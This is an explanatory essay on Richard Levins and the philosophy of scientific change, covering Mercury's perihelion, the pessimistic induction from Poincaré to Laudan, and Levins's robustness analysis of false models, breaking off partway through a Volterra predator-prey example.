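# Richard Levins on the turnover of scientific knowledge, and whether today's science will last

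## What it means for a scientific claim to be overturned

Scientists have given up much of what earlier scientists accepted. Physicists no longer think that heat is a fluid, or that an ether fills space and carries light. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether this record indicates how much of today's science will last. Lipton (2005), in *The truth about science*, expressed the suspicion that theories have a "sell-by date".

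Richard Levins (1930–2016) held that accepted science regularly proves wrong or limited and that today's science is no exception. He was an ecologist, mathematical biologist and Marxist philosopher of science at the Harvard School of Public Health, and had farmed in Puerto Rico before taking a doctorate in zoology. Mayer (2016), in *Richard Levins, 1930-2016*, ranked him among the most influential population biologists of the twentieth century.

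In a 1996 address, *When science fails us*, Levins spoke of meeting situations where old ideas "no longer hold good and perhaps never did". In the first case, the idea was right under some conditions but does not fit the new ones, while in the second it was wrong all along. Much of the disagreement about whether science lasts comes from people thinking of different kinds of failure and different sorts of claim.

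### Kinds of claim, and what can become of them

A science textbook mixes several kinds of claim. An observation is a report of what someone saw or an instrument registered, such as the black dot of Mercury touching the edge of the Sun at a certain minute on a certain day. A measured value is a number that scientists calculate from many observations, usually with a margin of error, such as the rate at which Mercury's orbit slowly swivels. A law is a general regularity, often written as an equation. Under Newton's law of gravity, for example, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. An explanatory theory is an account of what exists and how it produces the regularities, often through things that nobody can see.

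The borders between these kinds of claim are not sharp, since even a measured value involves some theory about how to get from the observations to the number. But the kinds differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. Lipton points out that theories go far beyond the data that support them, and would be of little interest if they did not. Explanatory theories can therefore be expected to fail more often than observations, though a particular theory may outlast a particular observation.

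Four things can happen to an accepted claim. Scientists may reject it as false, as they did with caloric, the fluid that many eighteenth-century chemists took heat to be. They may keep it for a narrower range of conditions than they first supposed. They may make it more precise. Or they may lose interest in it. Organic chemists used to identify an unknown compound by turning it into a solid derivative and comparing its melting point with those in published tables. Spectroscopy has made the tables mostly redundant, though the melting points in them are no less correct than before.

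A claim has been overturned if the relevant scientists once accepted it and later rejected it as false. Turnover is broader, covering any replacement of accepted claims by others over time, so a field can have a lot of turnover while overturning few claims. For measured values, the line between refinement and rejection is fairly clear. A new value within the old margin of error refines the old one, while a value far outside it shows that the old one was wrong. Laws and theories have no such margin, so it is debatable whether a replaced one was false.

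### Scientific realism and approximate truth

Scientific realism is the view that successful, mature theories are at least approximately true, including what they imply about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts something as observable if the unaided senses can detect it, which includes planets and platypuses but excludes proteins and protons. "Mature" is vaguer. It can mean that the field is well established, or that the theory has survived for a long time or under severe testing. Some realists look instead for successful predictions of unexpected phenomena.

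Most realists grant that even the best current theories are probably false in some respect, so they claim only that these theories are approximately true. Their traditional opponents, the instrumentalists, treat theories as tools for predicting observations. When one theory replaces another, instrumentalists lose little as long as predictions keep improving, but realists who believed in the unobservable entities or processes the old theory described have more to explain.

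A claim is approximately true if its errors are small or arise only under known conditions. This is easy to judge for a single number, such as when a table 1.02 metres long is described as one metre long. It is harder for a theory, because a theory has infinitely many consequences and there is no agreed way to add up their errors.

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for the idea that science advances by refutation, tried to define closeness to the truth by comparing what theories imply. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, B implies every falsehood that A implies, and A implies either more truths or fewer falsehoods than B. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed that, on this definition, a false theory can never be closer to the truth than another theory.

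To prove this, let A be a false theory with a false consequence *f*, and suppose A is closer to the truth than B because it implies some truth *t* that B does not. Then A also implies "*f* and *t*", which is false because *f* is. B does not imply it, because B does not imply *t*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which Popper's definition does not allow. Suppose instead that A is closer to the truth because it avoids some falsehood *g* that B implies. The statement "if *f* then *g*" follows from B, and it is true in standard logic because *f* is false. It does not follow from A, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also does not allow. Popper's definition therefore could not rank false theories against each other, which is what realists most wanted to do.

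Later definitions of approximate truth measure the average distance between the actual world and the possible worlds in which a theory is true, so the difficulty becomes how to define that distance. Lipton concludes that philosophers have no general account of approximate truth that is even roughly correct.

Most realists use a less formal standard. They count an older theory as approximately true if the newer one turns into it under the conditions where the older one worked well, which makes the older theory a "limiting case" of the newer. Norton (2025), in *Small-r realism*, objects that calling a theory "approximately true" doesn't specify which parts are right and which are wrong. The objection is fair for any theory that has not yet been replaced. Physicists can now tell the right parts of Newton's theory of gravity from the wrong ones, but they learned this from the theory that replaced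 it.

### Newton, Einstein and Mercury

Smith observes in *Closing the Loop* that in 1887, two centuries after Newton's *Principia*, no scientific theory had been tested more extensively or stringently than Newton's theory of gravity. Physicists were nevertheless replacing it three decades later.

Newton's theory could not account for a small part of the movement of Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2017), in *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, put the total movement at 575.3100 ± 0.0015 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's theory accounts for about 92% of this, which comes from the pull of the other planets, mainly Venus, Jupiter and Earth. The remaining drift, about 43 arcseconds per century, would take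 about three million years to carry the perihelion once round the Sun.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, after reanalyzing timings of the planet's passages across the Sun from 1697 to 1848. His figure was 38 arcseconds, which Simon Newcomb revised to 43 in 1882, according to *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* (2022). Astronomers first tried to preserve Newton's theory. Le Verrier had already predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, so another unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, was a sensible guess. The proposed planet, named Vulcan, does not exist. It was a failed conjecture more than an overturned claim, since astronomers as a body never accepted it. Others suggested dust near the Sun or proposed changing the inverse-square law.

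Albert Einstein obtained the missing amount in November 1915 from general relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time and not a force. The extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

6π*GM* / *c*²*p*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light and *p* a length that depends on the size and shape of the orbit, about 55 million kilometres for Mercury. This works out at a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and the total is 43. Einstein's paper, *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, compared this with the 45 ± 5 that astronomers then gave as the unexplained remainder. The formula has no adjustable constant that Einstein could have tuned to fit, and Will's review *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) adds that the new theory left the agreement for the other planets undisturbed.

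General relativity overturned some of Newton's claims but not others. The old observations still stand, and so does the Newtonian calculation that the other planets push Mercury's perihelion by about 530 arcseconds per century. Subtracting that figure from the observed motion leaves the 43 arcseconds that Einstein's theory explained. This was the best early evidence for general relativity, and it would have been lost if the Newtonian calculation had been badly wrong.

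Astronomers still use the inverse-square law too. Will (2018), in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance*, gives an equation for Mercury's acceleration that starts with Newton's term for the Sun's pull, adds a Newtonian term for the pull of another planet, and then adds corrections that are each divided by *c*². Many modern programs for computing planetary orbits use equations of this form. The corrections are tiny because gravity is weak at Mercury's distance and Mercury is slow compared with light. The ratio that sets their size, *GM*/*rc*², is about one part in 40 million there. They can be detected only because the perihelion shift builds up with each orbit.

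Physicists gave up the claim that Newton's law of gravitation holds exactly and everywhere. They also gave up its underlying assumptions that gravity acts instantly across empty space and that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

Whether Newton's law of gravity was restricted or rejected depends on how it is stated. The law is false if it is meant to hold exactly for all bodies, and it was false in 1687. It is true for slow bodies in weak gravity, to a stated number of decimal places, and it is hard to imagine what would overturn that claim. The most useful description seems to be that the law was restricted and the theory explaining it was overturned, since astronomers still use the equation but no longer believe that gravity is a force.

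Some philosophers object even to calling Newton's theory an approximation of Einstein's. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, argued that words change meaning between the theories. "Mass" is the standard example. In Newton's physics, a system's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in relativity energy also contributes. If the theories describe different quantities, it is unclear how one could be a slightly less accurate description of the same thing. Lipton likewise warns that presenting Einstein as a refinement of Newton hides a radical change of concepts. This is a serious objection to calling Newton's whole theory approximately true, but a much weaker one to saying the same of the equation, because an astronomer predicting Mercury's position next year gets nearly the same answer from either theory.

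Sometimes a measurement is overturned and the theory it challenged survives. In the 1960s Robert Dicke and collaborators inferred from the shape of the Sun's disk that the Sun was flattened enough to account for about four of Mercury's 43 arcseconds under Newtonian gravity. That would have left 39, too few for Einstein's theory but about right for a rival theory that Dicke had developed with Carl Brans. Park and colleagues put the contribution of the Sun's flattening at about 0.03 arcseconds, less than a hundredth of Dicke's figure.

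### An invented tally

Suppose a textbook contains 10 explanatory theories, 30 laws and 60 measurements. A century later, someone counts how many of these 100 claims scientists have rejected as false.

| Kind of claim | In the textbook | Later rejected | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory theories | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Laws | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Measurements | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All claims | 100 | 23 | 23% |

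Most of the accepted theories in this book are overturned, but that is not true of its laws, its measurements or its accepted claims as a whole.

The overall failure rate also depends on which claims are included and what counts as failure. If the publisher had printed another 100 measurements, failing at the same 10%, the rate for the book would fall from 23% to 16.5%, though the theories would have failed just as often. If 12 of the 21 surviving laws turn out, like Newton's, to hold only in a narrower range, anyone who counts restriction as failure will report 70% for the laws instead of 30%, and 35% for the book instead of 23%. People who measure failure rates in real scientific literature have to make the same choices.

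Philosophers also differ in what they count. The argument that Lipton discusses, in its crude form, counts theories, since it starts from the premise that all past theories have turned out false. Norton counts single propositions, and expects rare failures among them because science has so many. Norton compares this to a 20-year-old American who can expect to live another 20,319 days and who infers each day that today is not the last. On average, the inference is right 20,318 times and wrong once.

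Both ways of counting can fit the same history. But Norton's comparison gives every proposition equal weight, even though physicists who gave up Newton's force had to revise much more than a chemist who corrects one melting point.

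## The argument from discarded theories, 1902 to 1981

People drew gloomy conclusions from discarded theories long before philosophers named this reasoning the pessimistic induction. The argument is that most successful theories of the past were false, so most successful theories of the present are probably false too. Henri Poincaré and Hilary Putnam, two of the people who did most to make the argument famous, stated it only to answer it.

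### Poincaré and the bankruptcy of science

In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré (1902) described how the turnover of theories looks to an educated person outside science. This person sees physicists abandon one theory after another, "ruins piled upon ruins", expects current theories to be abandoned soon too, and decides that they are all worthless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this view to a quarrel in Paris around the 1890s over what critics called the bankruptcy of science. In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that our descendants would regard some of the century's science much as we regard medieval scholasticism, unless the century was an exception, which nobody had a right to suppose. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière had asked in 1889 whether natural selection might soon be as forgotten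 as the whirlpools of matter with which Descartes explained the motion of the planets. Biologists still accept natural selection 137 years later. Both men assumed that past science had a bad record and that the present had no special claim to be different, and later versions of the argument rely on the same assumptions.

The physiologist Charles Richet answered by arguing from the past to the opposite conclusion. In 1823 two researchers had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood, and forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin. The chemist Marcelin Berthelot replied that science had only ever promised to establish facts and the general relations between them, so nobody could accuse it of failing to reveal the nature of things. Berthelot's reply avoids the criticism, but only by giving up on the explanatory theories that the critics were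 complaining about.

Poincaré thought the outsider's scepticism superficial. He answered that the equations of an abandoned theory often outlive its picture of the world, so that theories "do not entirely perish" (preface to *Science and Hypothesis*). But he accepted the outsider's history and did not exempt the newest physics from it. It would be rash, he wrote, to say that belief in electrons would never undergo an eclipse. He also noticed that physicists sometimes revive discarded theories. Fifteen years earlier nothing had seemed more old-fashioned than Coulomb's electric fluids, and now they were back under the name of electrons. The number of theories that count as discarded therefore depends partly on the year in which they are counted.

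The quarrel faded over the next decade. Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, as the result of atoms hitting the particles. Their explanation won over leading scientists who had doubted that atoms exist. Perrin also worked out the weight and size of atoms, which made it hard to keep insisting that theories about invisible things come to nothing.

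### Kuhn on revolutions

The historical challenge returned with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which Kuhn (1962) attacked the idea that each generation simply adds to the scientific knowledge it inherits. He made the record of discarded theories harder to dismiss, though he did not conclude that today's theories are false.

Kuhn counted discarded theories as science, which means that science has included beliefs that contradict ours. He reported that historians who look closely at Aristotle's dynamics, or at the old chemistry of burning, become more and more certain that these views were no less scientific than current ones. If we called them myths instead, we would have to accept that the methods that now produce knowledge can also produce myths. Anyone who agrees with Kuhn has to include these theories in the record and can't dismiss them as never having been proper science.

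Kuhn argued against the idea that new theories absorb old ones. He used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that supplies a scientific community with its model problems and solutions. In a revolution, scientists replace a paradigm, wholly or partly, with an incompatible one. Kuhn reasoned that scientists look for a new theory when they cannot make some observation fit the old one. To help, the new theory must somewhere yield predictions that differ from those of the old theory. The two theories then contradict each other, so scientists cannot accept the new one without rejecting the old. Kuhn granted that a new theory could in principle deal only with things nobody had studied before, and so simply add to what scientists knew, but he thought history offered hardly any examples.

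Defenders of the stockpile replied that the evidence had only ever supported Newton's theory for fairly slow bodies and to a certain precision, and that nobody has refuted it within those limits. Kuhn answered that the same treatment would rescue any theory that competent scientists had ever used with success, including the phlogiston theory. Chemists thought that bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston as they burned. They took every metal to be an earth combined with phlogiston, which explained, among other things, why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Nobody has refuted this theory within the range of its successes either. And a scientist who may apply a theory only where others have already tested it cannot use it to investigate anything new.

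This seems right, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which of today's theories will last. Physicists learned the limits of Newton's law only from its successor, and if each of today's theories will also last within limits, nobody can yet say what those limits are.

Kuhn also pointed out that scientists can lose explanations in a revolution. When Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry displaced phlogiston, chemists lost their explanation of why metals are alike, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault theories for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Quantum mechanics later allowed them to explain colour and other qualities again. Similarly, many of Newton's contemporaries demanded a mechanism for gravity, physicists of the mid-eighteenth century accepted it as a basic property of matter, and Einstein later explained it.

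In a postscript dated 1969, Kuhn wrote that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, and called himself a convinced believer in scientific progress. But he saw "no coherent direction of ontological development" in the sequence from Aristotle to Newton to Einstein, meaning he did not see their theories getting steadily closer to a correct account of what exists. He thought Einstein's general relativity was in some important respects closer to Aristotle's physics than either was to Newton's.

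Kuhn's logical argument shows only that successive theories cannot both be exactly true, since two theories contradict each other even if they differ only in the eighth decimal place of one prediction. Most realists accept this anyway. His remark about direction is a greater threat to realism, because realists do say that later theories are closer to the truth about what exists. However, it rests on a handful of cases, all from the physical sciences. Kuhn's views are also hard for a pessimist to adopt. He doubted that "really there" means anything apart from a theory, and on Lipton's reading he held that scientists can only describe a world that their own theories have partly made. If so, it is unclear what a pessimist could mean by saying that the old theories were wrong about the world.

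### Putnam's meta-induction

By the 1970s philosophers were stating the historical argument more explicitly. In 1976 Mary Hesse proposed a "principle of no privilege", under which our own theories are as liable to radical change as past theories have proved to be. Every theory, she reasoned, implies some account of what the world is made of, and in the spirit of the principle we must call these accounts either all true or all false. Since they conflict, they cannot all be true, so they must all be false. The conflict alone shows only that at most one account is true, so Hesse needed her principle to rule out the possibility that ours is the true one.

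Putnam was then among the leading defenders of realism. In 1975 he had argued that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle, which is now known as the "no miracles" argument. He added in *Realism and Reason* that realism can be seen as an empirical theory, one that explains, for example, why earlier theories are so often limiting cases of later ones. This claim was risky because history can count against an empirical theory.

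In 1978 Putnam described how the failure of past theories could cast doubt on current ones. A term refers if it picks out something that exists, as "electron" does and "phlogiston" does not. Suppose it turned out that no theoretical term in the science of fifty or more years ago referred. The conclusion, in Putnam's words as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would be that "it will turn out that no term used now" refers either, except perhaps terms for observable things. He called this a "meta-induction" because it generalizes about scientific theories rather than about nature.

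Putnam did not believe the premise. He wanted a theory of reference that would make it false, and he developed one from the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke. On this causal theory, scientists who introduce the word "electricity" use it to name whatever causes certain effects. Later scientists can reject most of what the first ones believed about electricity and still be talking about the same thing. This let Putnam say that Niels Bohr's "electron" and John Dalton's "atom" referred to real things, though both men were wrong about a good deal. He agreed that "phlogiston" and "ether" did not.

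It is not obvious that he was entitled to the exceptions. Burning has a cause, and under the simple causal theory "phlogiston" should refer to it. Under that theory, almost any such term would refer to something. Philosophers have since amended the theory to require that the thing also fit some of the description that scientists gave of it. This allows "phlogiston" to fail to refer, but how much misdescription is too much becomes a matter of judgment.

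In 1981 William Newton-Smith, another realist, wrote that there was inductive support for thinking that any theory will prove false within about 200 years of its proposal. (Newton's theory of gravity lasted slightly longer, from 1687 to 1915.) Newton-Smith was willing to accept this pessimistic conclusion. All our theories may be false, but newer ones predict better than older ones, and he thought the best explanation was that they are getting nearer to the truth.

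### Laudan's attack on convergent realism

The American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, accepted Putnam's claim that realism can be tested empirically, and argued that it fails the test. He targeted a group of claims he found mainly in Putnam, Newton-Smith and Richard Boyd. The first were that theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, that later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones, and that their central terms refer to things that exist. Others were that new theories keep their predecessors as limiting cases and explain why those predecessors worked. The last was that these claims best explain the success of science, so that success is evidence for them. Laudan admitted that probably no realist held all of them.

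He counted a theory as successful if scientists had used it to explain many kinds of things and had confirmed some of its predictions. He set the bar this low because realists want to explain why science in general works. On a very strict standard, most of science would be unsuccessful, and realists would have no general success to explain.

Laudan first argued that we cannot expect a theory to succeed just because it is right about what exists. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because atomic theories did so badly. William Prout's idea that the heavier elements are built out of hydrogen met one apparent refutation after another through most of the nineteenth century. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents failed for about thirty years before geologists modified and accepted it. Yet by Putnam's standards, the central terms of all these theories referred to real things.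 Appealing to approximate truth instead of reference does not help much, since no realist had defined it in a way that guaranteed an approximately true theory would succeed. Even if a theory had far more true consequences than false ones, every consequence tested so far could be false.

The more famous part of the paper concerns the opposite inference, from success to truth. Laudan assumed that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms do not refer. If nothing like a gene existed, no theory of genes would be close to the truth, however well it had done in tests. He then listed theories that he took to have been successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms, as we now believe, referred to nothing:

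- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the theory of humours in medicine
- the effluvial theory of static electricity
- catastrophist geology, with its worldwide flood
- the chemists' theory of phlogiston
- the caloric theory
- the theory that heat is a vibration
- physiologists' theories of a vital force
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
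- circular inertia, the idea that undisturbed motion continues in a circle
- the spontaneous generation of living things

These theories differ widely, as three of them show. According to the effluvial theory, rubbing a piece of amber releases a fine stream of matter, which moves nearby scraps of paper by touching them. This explained attraction at a time when most natural philosophers thought that bodies could act on each other only by contact. The theory did much less to explain charging by induction, in which a charged body electrifies another without touching it. Kuhn says electricians recognized this effect for what it was only after they had learned to tolerate forces that act at a distance.

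The phlogiston theory explained more phenomena. Chemists said that a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and that charcoal turns ore into metal because it has plenty of phlogiston to pass on. The theory also explained the acids that form when sulphur or carbon burns. Lavoisier reversed the basic picture, arguing that a burning body takes in oxygen rather than giving off phlogiston.

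The optical ether had stronger evidence behind it. Physicists thought of light as waves in the ether and used this idea to explain reflection, refraction, interference, diffraction and polarization. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory also made the seemingly absurd prediction that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot. Laudan wrote that if this does not count as empirical success, nothing does. He recalled James Clerk Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists nonetheless dropped it after Einstein's special theory of relativity, which does not need such a medium.

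Laudan's comparison of the ether with atoms damages the realist case. In the 1830s and 1840s, ether theories were far more successful than atomic ones. A realist of that time who used success as a guide to what exists would have been wrong to believe in the ether and to doubt atoms.

The list, Laudan wrote, "could be extended ad nauseam". He suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we now think referred to real things, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose terms did not. On that estimate, only about one successful past theory in seven had terms that referred to things that exist. But he introduced the figure with "I daresay", and he said elsewhere in the paper that a proper test would need a much more extensive search of the historical record than he could make there.

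Some of Laudan's other examples do not depend on whether a theory's terms refer to real things. Geologists between about 1920 and 1960 did successful work while denying that continents move sideways. Chemists of the 1920s assumed that the atomic nucleus has no internal structure. Continents and nuclei exist, so the terms referred, but he could think of no sense in which these assumptions were nearly true. These cases are less famous than the list but arguably harder for a realist to dismiss, because they are recent and a better theory of reference would not answer them.

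Laudan also denied that physicists had kept their old theories as limiting cases. For one theory to be a limiting case of another, he argued, the newer theory must give nearly the same value, under suitable conditions, to every quantity in the older one. Nineteenth-century physicists made claims about the ether's density and compressibility. Relativity leaves out the ether and so cannot assign it a density. At most, then, some of the old laws are limiting cases of the new ones, much as with Newton's theory of gravity.

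His last complaint was about the form of the realists' reasoning. They argue that realism is probably true because it would explain the success of science. But their opponents already deny that a theory is probably true just because it has true consequences, so they are unlikely to accept the same inference for realism itself.

Still, Laudan did not claim to have refuted realism in principle. He wrote that all of us would like it to be true, but that nobody had yet given good reasons for thinking it is.

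### The inductive argument and the counterexample argument

Philosophers have found two different arguments in Laudan's list. The inductive argument is the one that most people have in mind when they speak of the pessimistic induction:

1. Most successful theories of the past were false about unobservable things.
2. Present successful theories do not differ from past ones in any way that makes them much more likely to be true.
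3. So most present successful theories are probably false about unobservable things.

A critic can defeat this argument by showing that the record is better than premise 1 implies, or that Laudan's examples are a poor sample of it. A critic can also attack premise 2 by identifying something present theories have that past ones lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this second approach, objecting that the argument makes the evidence for any particular current theory irrelevant to whether it is true. That would be strange, because scientists would have no reason to collect evidence if no amount of it could improve a theory's chances.

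The counterexample argument has a more modest conclusion:

1. If success were good evidence of approximate truth, then successful theories that are nowhere near the truth would be rare.
2. Such theories are not rare, as the ether, caloric and others show.
3. So success is not good evidence of approximate truth.

A realist can respond to this argument by denying that the discarded theories were successful in the relevant sense, or by saying that they were approximately true, at least in the parts that produced their success.

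The counterexample argument also avoids a puzzle about the inductive one. We believe that the ether does not exist because we accept the physics that replaced it, so it seems odd to use the ether as evidence that present physics is probably false. Stathis Psillos, a realist, showed in 1996 that a pessimist can escape this puzzle by accepting present theories only for the sake of argument. If present theories are approximately true, then many successful past theories were not, because they disagree with present theories about what exists. Success is therefore not a reliable sign of truth, and we lose our reason for thinking that present theories are approximately true.

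Laudan's own conclusions fit the counterexample argument better than the inductive one. He wrote that a theory's success does not justify thinking that all or most of its central terms refer to real things, which is a claim about evidence rather than a prediction. If the counterexample argument works, the success of today's theories is no reason to expect their accounts of unobservable things to survive, but they might, whereas the inductive argument predicts that they will not.

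The stronger the realist's claim, the fewer counterexamples are needed to refute it. If the claim is that success without truth would be a miracle, one clear case is enough, because nobody thinks the ether theory's success was a miracle. Brad Wray reads Laudan in roughly this way, as refuting a universal claim with single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that history then plays no role, since a false but successful theory from the present would work equally well. This is true, but scientists usually discover that a successful theory is false only when they have a better one, so most of the clear cases will be old.

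Most realists claim only that a theory's success makes it probably true, and twelve counterexamples are weak evidence against that claim. If nine out of ten successful theories were approximately true, 120 successful theories would include about twelve false ones, as many as Laudan listed, and success would still be a good guide to truth. It would be a very poor guide if six successful theories were false for every one that was approximately true. Against a moderate realist, the ratio therefore matters far more than the list, and Laudan gave no evidence for the ratio.

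### Were the listed theories mature or successful?

Realists quickly objected that many of the theories on the list did not belong there. They had claimed only that successful theories in mature sciences are approximately true, and many thought that success should include predicting things nobody had expected. Humoral medicine and the theory of crystalline spheres hardly meet either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone would seriously consider the evidence for such theories as strong as the evidence for their modern counterparts.

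Laudan had anticipated part of this. He complained that realists tended to define a mature science as one in which new theories keep the old ones as limiting cases. If so, it is true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories, and history cannot test the claim. He also pointed out that realists had set out to explain why science works, and that immature sciences had often worked too. Neither reply is decisive, because a realist can define maturity in some other way, such as by how long a field has had agreed methods and background theories, and can settle for explaining only the more impressive successes.

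His better reply was that some theories on the list pass the test. The optical and electromagnetic ethers come from nineteenth-century mathematical physics, and Putnam himself had said that physics is a mature science if anything is. Fresnel's bright spot was as surprising a prediction as a realist could ask for. Caloric, which Lavoisier and Laplace both used, also stays on the list under stricter standards. Timothy Lyons in 2002 and Peter Vickers in 2013 compiled new lists, concentrating on theories that had led to impressive predictions. Both left out the humours and the spheres but kept caloric, phlogiston and Fresnel's ether. They also added newer cases, such as Bohr's theory of the atom, from which Bohr correctly predicted the spectral lines of ionized helium.

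Stricter standards therefore affect the two arguments differently. The counterexample argument loses its weakest cases and keeps its strongest, so it is if anything easier to defend. The inductive argument depends on a proportion, and Laudan offered one, without counting, for theories that were successful in his own loose sense. Nobody can assume that the same proportion holds for theories that made successful surprising predictions without counting those theories.

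## Levins on false models and robust results, from 1966

Laudan thought realists have to explain successful theories that turn out to be false. Population biologists routinely face a milder form of this problem, because they know their mathematical models are false when they write them down. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how biologists could still learn something true from such models. He proposed deriving the same result from several models that are false in different ways. If this works, scientists can have good reason to trust a result without deriving it from a true theory.

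### Why biologists use false models

In the mid-1960s geneticists usually studied one species at a time in an unchanging environment. Ecologists followed several interacting species but treated the members of each as genetically alike. Levins thought species could evolve about as fast as their numbers rose and fell, so biologists had to study evolution and population change together. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime. The computers of the time could not solve the equations, and nobody could have made sense of the solution anyway. Computers have improved enormously since then, but measuring the quantities and interpreting the solution remain difficult.

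Biologists therefore simplify. Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise, but he held that nobody can maximize all three together. Fishery biologists tended to give up generality. They measured a few quantities for one species and made exact short-term predictions about it. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations that left out a lot and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They might assume only that a curve rises or falls, and predict only that some quantity would be larger on islands than on the mainland.

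Levins wrote that "all models are both true and false", because almost any plausible relation between things in nature holds somewhere, if only rarely and slightly, and every model leaves out a great deal. He judged a model by whether it led biologists to good, testable hypotheses about important problems.

He also thought that biologists usually outgrow a model rather than refute it. J.B.S. Haldane, R.A. Fisher and Sewall Wright, who founded mathematical population genetics, all assumed a constant environment, though they knew environments change. The assumption did no harm because they were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will lie between the effects of those two constant values. By the 1960s biologists were asking how a varying environment affects a species, so a model that assumed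 a constant one was no use to them.

Discarding this model did not overturn an accepted claim, because nobody had ever accepted that environments are constant. A pessimist who counted every discarded model in biology as a failure would include many cases like this one.

### The intersection of independent lies

If a model is partly false, a result derived from it may depend on the false part. Levins contrasted this with reading a map. We all know that places next to each other on the map are adjacent on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model, it is often unclear which features correspond to something real.

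Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models still lead to similar results, biologists have what he called a robust theorem, which depends little on the details of any one model. He summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

His own example concerned the niche, the range of conditions in which a species can live. Suppose one type of insect doubles its numbers under wet conditions and shrinks to a fifth under dry ones, while another type holds steady in both. If every insect spends half its life in wet patches and half in dry ones, the specialist's growth is the average of the two effects. It multiplies by 1.1 in each generation and outgrows the generalist. If instead the whole habitat is wet one year and dry the next, the effects multiply. The specialist's numbers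 fall to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of their previous level every two years, and it soon dies out. Patchiness in space can therefore favour specialists, while change over time favours species with broad niches.

Levins derived this from three models. The first had two distinct environments and a set of possible body types, each of which did worse the further conditions were from its ideal. The second had a continuous range of environments and gave the species a fixed total of fitness to spread across them. The results agreed, but in both models Levins had worked out what would be best for the species and left out genetics, and he saw this as a shared weakness. He therefore built a third model, with one gene in two variants, and got much the same result. He was looking for the assumptions his models shared and trying to do without them.

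He also gave an example of a theorem that fails the test. The standard equation for a population that levels off at a ceiling implies that species with a higher natural rate of increase have smaller average populations. But the equation also makes a population with a high rate of increase crash faster when it is above the ceiling. Nobody had intended this, and it may not be true of real species. Adding a term for losses to an outside predator can reverse the theorem's result. Levins called the theorem interesting but fragile, and said that biologists could not assert it as a fact.

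### Predators, prey and pesticide

Levins mentioned Vito Volterra's equations for predators and prey as an example of models that give up realism. Philosophers later made a result from these equations their favourite illustration of robustness. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, describes how Volterra arrived at this result. When fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, fishery statistics showed the share of predatory fish rising. Their share fell again when fishing recovered after the war. Volterra wanted to know why fishing harmed predators more than their prey.

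Let *x* be the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. The equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *axy*

d*y*/d*t* = *abxy* − *my*

where *r* is the rate at which prey multiply when there are no predators, *a* is the rate at which each predator catches prey, *b* is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and *m* is the predators' death rate. The prey stop changing in number when *r* = *ay*, and the predators when *abx* = *m*. So at equilibrium there are *m*/(*ab*) prey and *r*/*a* predators, and the ratio of predators to prey is *rb*/*m*.

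In this model the populations cycle forever, but their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. The prey's growth rate per head is *r* − *ay*, and it must average zero over a full cycle because the prey population returns to its starting size. The average of *y* is therefore *r*/*a*, and the same reasoning gives an average of *m*/(*ab*) for the prey.

Now suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it. The pesticide lowers *r* from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises *m* from 0.5 to 0.7. The pests increase by 40%, because their equilibrium depends on the predators' death rate and not on their own growth rate. The predators fall by 20%. This is an example of the Volterra principle, which says that harming both predators and prey shifts the balance towards the prey.

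The equations are unrealistic because the prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators, and the predators never get full. The table shows what happens to the result when we correct these faults, using *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.5. In the last row, each predator can eat only so much, and we set the limit so that there are again 100 prey before spraying.

| Model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after | Predators per prey |
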